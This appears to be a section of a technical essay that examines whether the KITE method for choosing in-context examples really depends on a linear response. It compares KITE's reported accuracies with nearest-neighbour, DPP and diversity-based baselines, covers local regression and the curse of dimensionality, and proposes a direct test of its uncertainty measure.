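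This reply works for OpenAI's text embeddings, which all have length one. Singh and colleagues did not rescale the embeddings they used, and those from BERT, the encoder in their main tests on open models, differ in length, though probably by far less than a factor of ten.

Equal lengths protect the later picks less well. Let the query be (1, 0) and β = 0.02, and suppose the prompt already contains (0.96, 0.28). The example (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the query and would gain 2.0. The example (0, 1) is perpendicular to the query but would gain 3.7, because it better cancels the first example's unwanted second coordinate. Its label then enters the prediction with a weight of −0.28. If the response is not linear out to (0, 1), about 28% of the departure from linearity there ends up in the prediction.

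A simple remedy is to shortlist the query's nearest neighbours and apply the rule only to them. Singh and colleagues suggest this to save time for banks with far more than 10,000 examples. The shortlist would also act as a window, and choosing its size would involve the same trade-off as choosing h.

### The cost of a window in many dimensions

When the input has d coordinates, the bias of a local linear fit is still of order h², but the variance is of order 1/(nhᵈ), because the number of examples in the window shrinks with the d-th power of its width. Ruppert and Wand (1994), in *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression*, derived the bias and variance for several predictors. With the best window width, the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). Halving this error takes about 2.4 times as many examples in one dimension, 11 times as many in ten, and 10⁵⁸ times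 as many in 768.

Taylor and Einbeck, in *Challenging the curse of dimensionality in multivariate local linear regression*, quote the statistician David Scott as saying that a neighbourhood in many dimensions is almost never both local and non-empty. If points were spread evenly through a cube with 768 dimensions, a smaller cube containing one point in a thousand would need sides 99.1% as long as the original's.

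According to Taylor and Einbeck, local linear regression can become unreliable at three or four dimensions. They predicted the body mass of chamois, a kind of goat-antelope, from eight variables, using 12,000 animals to fit the model. Of 2,000 test animals, they kept the 599 with the most data nearby. Some predictions for these were still wrong by as much as 200, although the masses covered a range of only about 40. In their simulations, they removed the worst errors by setting a stricter threshold and making no predictions where data were sparse.

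SST-5 has fewer examples than the chamois data and nearly a hundred times as many coordinates. This comparison overstates the difficulty if the embeddings lie close to a surface with only a few dimensions, as they may for reviews that differ mainly in tone and subject. Even then, a local linear fit to five examples can estimate very few slopes from the data, and the penalty determines the rest.

A better measure of distance could also help. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that kernel regression measures similarity by distance alone, while attention can learn from the responses which differences between inputs matter. KITE cannot use this learned similarity because its embeddings come from a separate encoder.

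### Transformers as local regressors

If a transformer gives nearby examples more weight by itself, local linearity could describe what it does with a prompt. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a softmax attention layer on regression tasks amounts to learning the window of a kernel regression. When the training functions are constant, the best window is infinite, because averaging all the labels removes the most noise. When the functions vary quickly, the best window is narrower. Linear attention cannot adapt in this way, because rescaling its scores leaves the relative weights of the labels unchanged.

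Kernel regression fits a local constant rather than a local line. Fan shows that this adds a bias, which depends on the function's slope and on how unevenly the examples are spread. The bias is of order h at the edge of the data, where h is the bandwidth, compared with h² in the interior, and a query is likely to be near an edge when the data has many dimensions.

Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, designed a new attention layer to avoid this bias. For a query q, and for examples with features kᵢ and values vᵢ, it minimises

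½ Σ wᵢ‖vᵢ − b − W(kᵢ − q)‖² + λ‖W‖²

and returns b. The weights wᵢ fall with distance from q. The layer has to invert a matrix built from wᵢ(kᵢ − q)(kᵢ − q)ᵀ, which is weighted and centred on the query, whereas KITE's V is neither. Zuo and colleagues prove that if the true function is not linear, the error of a single linear fit for all queries never falls to zero, however many examples there are. The errors of local constant and local linear fits do, and the local linear fit converges faster when the function is steep at the edge of the data.

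An ordinary softmax layer does not perform this fit in one step, but a stack of layers can come close. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, construct one as follows:

1. Three blocks of layers subtract the query from every example's input and compute weights that fall with distance.
2. Further blocks compute powers and products of the centred inputs, for fits with curves as well as lines.
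3. The remaining blocks solve the weighted least-squares problem by gradient descent.

The number of blocks grows only logarithmically with the number of examples. Ching and colleagues also prove that a transformer with the lowest error on enough training tasks reaches the best possible rate. For functions with two derivatives, that rate is again n^(−4/(4+d)), so error still falls more slowly as the dimension d grows.

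In a simulation with three-dimensional inputs and 15 to 35 examples per prompt, a trained 12-block transformer had lower errors than a local cubic fit with a tuned window, and the errors of both fell similarly as examples were added. This is encouraging for short prompts, but the transformer was trained on smooth functions, and a similar decline in errors doesn't prove that it used the constructed algorithm. The ragged boundaries that Zhao and colleagues found in language models are hard to reconcile with a smooth local fit, at least at the scale of their grid.

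### Banks that contain several tasks

The coefficients could also depend on the query because the bank mixes several tasks. Suppose some reviews have labels for overall sentiment, with θ = (0.5, 0.5), and others for the acting alone, with θ = (0.5, 0). The fixed-label argument then applies only within each task, and a query about the acting can have different coefficients from a query about the whole film.

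The selection rule now has to find examples from the right task. Embeddings of the text alone may not help, because the bank could contain the same review twice with different labels, and KITE would score both copies equally. Choosing by similarity was also unreliable in Zhang and colleagues' test with mixed linear functions, and their method needs labelled queries.

The language model also has to identify the task. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which each prompt came from one of three families of functions, one of them linear. After a few examples, a transformer's error was close to that of an ideal predictor given the correct family in advance. The transformer needed more examples for harder mixtures. It identified the task from the labelled examples, whereas under the proposed reading of KITE the query must determine the task.

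If examples have to reveal the task, the most useful ones have labels that differ between tasks. The review of the cast, (2, 0), has a label of 1 under both sets of coefficients above, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The review of the plot, (0, −2), can, because its label is −1 for sentiment and 0 for acting. Yet with β = 1 and an empty prompt, KITE gives the review of the cast four times the gain of the review of the plot.

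This reading has limited relevance to KITE's experiments, where each bank came from a single dataset. It would also divide some of these banks too finely. CommonsenseQA questions, for instance, have different answer options, so almost every question would need its own θ.

### Coefficients for the model's own responses

The remaining possibility is that θ describes the language model's answers, not the labels in the bank. Some of KITE's wording supports this reading, since its first version says that it models the language model as a linear function of input embeddings. If this reading is right, the bank's labels don't restrict θ, and it can vary freely with the query.

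But the labels are then no longer measurements of θ, so KITE could not estimate θ by fitting a ridge regression to them. One would have to run the model on each example and record its answer, much as SAL samples labels from the model. Those answers would depend on the examples already in the prompt, since the examples are included to change the model's answers. So θ would depend on the chosen set as well as the query, and measurements from one prompt would not carry over directly to the next.

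The objective would have to change as well. A low zᵀV⁻¹z would now mean that an observer could predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A selection rule would therefore need to compare the predicted answer with the correct one on queries with known labels. Zhang and colleagues' gradient method does this without using zᵀV⁻¹z.

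## Whether linearity explains the gains in accuracy

A selection rule can raise accuracy even if the assumption behind it is false. KITE's rule is derived by assuming a linear response, but kernels and several probabilistic models lead to nearly the same rule. A simple preference for relevant and varied examples may also often produce similar prompts. Higher accuracy therefore supports linearity only if the strictly linear rule does better than methods that don't assume linearity.

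### KITE against four baselines

In the first version of KITE, Singh and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on five datasets. Besides SST-5, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, they used MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each prompt had 50 examples, or as many as would fit. They took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

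This table gives the average accuracy over the five datasets. DPP stands for determinantal point process, the method that favours sets of examples that are both relevant and varied.

| Method | GPT-Neo | Qwen | Llama | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.1 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 57.9 |
| Keyword search | 49.9 | 66.1 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.1 | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.5 |
| DPP | 49.3 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 60.4 |
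| KITE | 52.5 | 67.6 | 66.9 | 62.3 |

Singh and colleagues count KITE as the most accurate method in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Their figures show 12, because on HellaSwag with GPT-Neo, choosing examples at random scored higher than KITE (41.75% against 41.68%). Keyword search, which uses neither embeddings nor a linear model, achieves more than half of KITE's improvement over random choice.

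For each task, the last row also gives the best result from three kernels (linear, polynomial and Gaussian), measured on the same questions as the reported accuracy, rather than the result of a single method. Only the linear kernel corresponds to the assumption that y = x·θ + η.

### One kernel at a time

Singh and colleagues give separate results for each kernel on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| Dataset | Keyword search | DPP | KITE, linear | KITE, cubic | KITE, Gaussian |
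|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 47.86 | 47.88 | 47.95 | 48.38 | 49.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.02 | 70.05 | 69.86 | 71.06 | 71.25 |
| MRPC | 73.77 | 74.25 | 75.27 | 71.22 | 67.15 |
| QNLI | 71.11 | 70.53 | 70.46 | 70.38 | 71.05 |
| HellaSwag | 67.85 | 69.32 | 67.18 | 71.02 | 70.67 |
| Average | 66.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 66.4 | 65.9 |

The linear version beats DPP on two datasets and loses on three. It leads by less than one question out of 1,101 on SST-5 and by about four out of 408 on MRPC. None of the three kernels has a clearly higher average than DPP, so KITE's lead of 1.2 points on this model comes entirely from using different kernels for different datasets.

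Some of that lead may be real. The eight-point gap between the linear and Gaussian kernels on MRPC is probably too large to be chance, and someone who chose the kernel on separate questions might keep part of the gain. But a gain from choosing the kernel is not evidence for linearity. On HellaSwag, it comes from not using the linear kernel, which scored almost four points lower than the cubic one.

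Qwen's results in this comparison give no reason to prefer the linear account to one based on relevance and variety. They don't show that the linear assumption is false, because even if the response were linear, DPP might still choose equally good examples for other reasons. The comparison also covers only one small model.

The June 2026 revision compares three methods on SST-5 with Qwen3 1.7B, each with the same seven kernels. Nearest neighbours scored between 50.66% and 50.68%, DPP between 49.50% and 50.59%, and KITE between 48.50% and 50.77%. The linear version of KITE scored lowest of all 21 combinations. KITE's best score was 0.09 points, or one question, higher than the best for nearest neighbours.

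Reporting the best kernel's score helps KITE more than it helps nearest neighbours, whose results barely depend on the kernel. If five kernels were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would on average be 1.2 points above their common mean. The comparison with DPP is fairer because DPP's results also vary between kernels.

Results for commercial models are more favourable to the linear rule. The next table gives averages over seven classification datasets, with five examples per prompt and the linear kernel for every method.

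| Model | Nearest neighbours | DPP | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 77.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.8 |

The linear version of KITE beats nearest neighbours by 0.4 points on average and DPP by 0.7. With about 500 questions per dataset, gaps of a few tenths of a point for a single model could easily be due to chance. Other tables in the revision give averages about two points higher for the same setting, even for nearest neighbours, so the differences between columns are more useful than the absolute scores.

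One of those tables averages KITE's accuracy over the four models for each kernel and diversity weight. The linear kernel without the diversity term scored 81.2%, matching the best of the other settings, so the simplest version of the rule was arguably good enough here. Without that term, though, all five kernels scored between 80.8% and 81.2%. These accuracies therefore can't distinguish a linear response from the nonlinear ones that the other kernels imply.

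KITE also did well on tasks where its equation hardly makes sense. On three sets of questions with free-text answers and one set of school mathematics problems, the version with the best kernel beat nearest neighbours by 0.2 to 1.8 points on average, depending on the model. Its largest gain was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In KITE's equation, y is a single number, but the name of a person or a city has no natural place on a numerical scale. The gain on TriviaQA more likely comes from the choice of relevant examples than from a linear relationship between questions and answers.

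### Linearity in another model's features

In the main tests on open models, the vector x comes from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. In the tests on commercial models, it comes from a separate embedding model. The model that answers the question never receives these vectors. KITE therefore assumes that the response is linear in another model's features, not in the answering model's own embeddings or hidden states.

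KITE's results don't depend much on which encoder supplies the features. Its lead over nearest neighbours on the four commercial models was 0.8 to 1.3 points with OpenAI's embeddings and 1.0 to 2.1 points with NV-Embed-v2. Singh and colleagues describe the method as robust across five encoders related to BERT. If the response were exactly linear in the features of two encoders, A and B, then x_A·θ_A would have to equal x_B·θ_B for every text. That could be roughly true of a simple property such as sentiment. Another explanation for the similar results, which assumes less, is that all these encoders place similar texts close together.

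Changing the features can also change the rule's choices without affecting linearity. In the film-review case, suppose we multiply the story coordinate by 3. The review of the cast is still (2, 0), the review of the plot becomes (0, −6), and the query becomes (2, −3). A response that was linear with θ = (0.5, 0.5) is still linear, now with θ = (0.5, 0.167).

| First pick, with β = 1 | Gain before rescaling | Gain after rescaling |
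|---|---|---|
| Review of the cast | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Review of the plot | 0.8 | 8.8 |

Rescaling a coordinate of the embedding makes the rule select the review of the plot instead, because the ridge penalty penalizes large coefficients and rescaling changes which coefficients are large. The rule therefore depends on the geometry of the embedding as well as on linearity, and a good result could come mainly from an encoder that gives important features large scales.

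In the commercial tests, some linear rule would almost certainly fit the bank's labels. If 2,000 embeddings with 3,072 coordinates each are linearly independent, some θ fits any set of numerical labels exactly, including random ones. The fit is informative only if the same θ also gives the right response at a new query, and measuring accuracy tests this only indirectly.

### What the artificial data predict

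Singh and colleagues tested the linear version of KITE on artificial data generated from a linear rule. In their first test, its error was about a quarter that of nearest neighbours. In the second, it had no advantage when the queries were not shifted.

If language models behaved like the artificial problem in the first result, where the error fell by three quarters, we would expect a large improvement. On Qwen 2.5, however, the linear version's average accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than that of nearest neighbours. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a smaller numerical error doesn't necessarily change which label scores highest. The artificial problem was also much easier, with five examples in five dimensions.

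The simulated data also gave KITE an advantage that text may not. Singh and colleagues drew each coordinate with a standard deviation of 5 and gave every label noise with a standard deviation of 1. Some inputs were therefore much longer than others, and longer inputs give more precise estimates. Doubling an input's length quarters the variance of the estimate in that direction, and KITE's rule exploits this. A film review with a long embedding doesn't have a more reliable label, and OpenAI's embeddings all have the same length anyway.

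### Relevance and variety without a regression

If relevance and variety are what matter, a rule that contains nothing else should also work. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, tested such a rule. It starts with the example most similar to the query, then repeatedly adds the example with the highest value of

½ · (similarity to the query) + ½ · (1 − average similarity to the examples already chosen).

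The formula has no labels, coefficients or design matrix. It was compared with choosing examples at random, choosing the most similar examples, and choosing the most similar examples from a varied pool of 100. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B with four examples.

| Task | Random | Most similar | Similar, from varied pool | Similar and varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
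| CommonsenseQA | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| GeoQuery, questions into database code | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
| SQuAD reading comprehension | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

On GeoQuery, the combined rule beat similarity alone by 5 to 11 points across three models and two prompt sizes. Variety can therefore help a lot without a regression. It helped more on questions that a fine-tuned model got wrong without examples, perhaps because harder questions combine more elements and no single example contains them all.

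Variety doesn't help on every dataset. On SST-2, the combined rule did worse than similarity alone in all six comparisons, and on CommonsenseQA it gained only 0.1 points on average. KITE with its best kernel beat nearest neighbours by 3.0 to 4.6 points on SST-5, another set of film reviews, and by 0.7 to 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA. Relevance and variety may therefore not explain all of KITE's gains, although the studies used different encoders and numbers of examples.

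The unexplained part does not seem to come from linearity either. On Qwen 2.5, the linear version of KITE beat nearest neighbours by 1.3 points on SST-5, about the same as DPP, and it lost to them by 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The larger gains appeared only with the nonlinear kernels.

The SQuAD results are a problem for both explanations. Random examples beat the most similar ones in all six comparisons, although they presumably cover much less of the query and so leave predictive uncertainty higher. Xiao and colleagues suspect that irrelevant text in the passages makes similar examples misleading. When they removed much of that text, scores rose by 2.5 points with the most similar examples and by 1.2 with random ones, for the same model and prompt size. This supports their suspicion, but random examples were still slightly ahead.

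### Why variety can be a result of linearity

Xiao and colleagues use their own linear model to explain the value of variety. They assume that the labels are exactly linear in the features, and that the language model predicts with the smallest coefficients that fit the examples in the prompt. These coefficients are the limit of the ridge solution as β shrinks to zero. Each feature is 1 if a problem requires a certain skill and 0 if it doesn't.

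An example with four skills illustrates both their theorems. The query needs the first two skills, so z = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the prompt already contains (1, 0, 1, 0). The candidates below are all equally similar to the query. The last column shows the expected squared error if each coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as Xiao and colleagues assume.

| Second example | Query skills covered | Shares a skill with the first example | Expected squared error |
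|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | One | Yes | 0.22 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | Both | Yes | 0.22 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | Both | No | 0.08 |

A rule based on similarity alone scores them all equally. The combined rule picks the last, which shares nothing with the first example. The last two rows show that variety can help even when both candidates complete the coverage of the query. If the two examples share an irrelevant skill, its effect adds up in the prediction, while the effects of two different irrelevant skills are more likely to offset the rest of the error.

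KITE's relevance term also selects the last example, for any β and without a diversity term. The linear model therefore predicts that varied examples help, but this benefit could also explain the gains in accuracy without linearity. Xiao and colleagues' experiments can't show which explanation is right, and neither can their theorems, because they assume that the language model performs least squares.

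### Testing predicted against actual error

A better test would compare the quantity that KITE minimises, zᵀV⁻¹z, with the measured error. If θ has the Gaussian prior that matches the ridge penalty, this quantity is the expected squared error of the fit at the query. The linear model therefore predicts that prompts with twice the value of zᵀV⁻¹z have twice the mean squared error. Comparing the average accuracy of selection methods doesn't test this prediction, because a method can select good prompts for several reasons at once.

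The closest evidence comes from other procedures, and it does not show whether the uncertainty predicts the errors of an ordinary prompted model. In SIFT, a similar uncertainty had a correlation of about 0.4 with the error that remained after fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues report that experiments on real data support their related measure, but their method computes its answers with a separate least-squares formula.

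Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, have already collected the kind of data such a test needs. They ran each training query with many random sets of examples, one example per class, and recorded whether the language model answered correctly. They trained small models to predict success from the query and the examples. Using these predictions to accept or reject random sets gave Llama 3 8B an average accuracy of 77.6% on five datasets, compared with 73.3% for a single random set and 74.8% for keyword search. Success is therefore at least partly predictable before the language model runs.

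To test KITE's assumption, one could replace the trained predictor with zᵀV⁻¹z:

1. For each query, draw many sets of five examples from its nearest few hundred neighbours. Sets from the whole bank would mostly miss the query's features and have nearly the same high uncertainty.
2. Compute the uncertainty of each set.
3. Run the language model with each set in a random order, and record its answer and the probability it gave to the correct one.
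4. Compare only sets for the same query. An unusual query might have both a high uncertainty and a low success rate, which would create a correlation even if the choice of examples made no difference.
5. Among those sets, compare ones with equal average similarity to the query, so that the result doesn't merely confirm that similar examples help.

The comparisons in the last two steps need a lot of data because single answers are noisy. For example, *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) compared 60 sets of five demonstrations on each of seven robot-style tasks. The rank correlation between a set's similarity to the test scenes and its success averaged only 0.10, but with ten trials per set, chance alone could account for 73% to 100% of the variation in success.

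For text, collecting enough data would take little computing time. Twenty sets for each of the 1,101 SST-5 questions would give about 22,000 answers. If accuracy were near 50%, the difference in accuracy between the half of the sets with lower uncertainty and the half with higher uncertainty would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a real difference of two points would probably be visible. Singh and colleagues measured 0.23 seconds per question for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ten times as many examples in the prompt. At that speed, the runs would take less than an hour and a half on one graphics card. Matching the sets on similarity would discard some of the data and require more runs.

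If the uncertainty no longer predicted errors once the sets of examples were equally similar to the query, nearest neighbours would explain the result just as well. If it still predicted them, that would support the least-squares account of how examples combine. One could then compute the uncertainty for the same sets with a Gaussian kernel, to test whether the linear version predicts errors any better than the Gaussian one.

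A more direct test on the same data would be to fit ridge regression to each set of examples and compare its answer with the language model's. Agreement on correct answers would be weak evidence, since any two accurate methods would agree on them. It would be stronger evidence if both made the same mistakes, and if changing the examples changed those mistakes in the same way.
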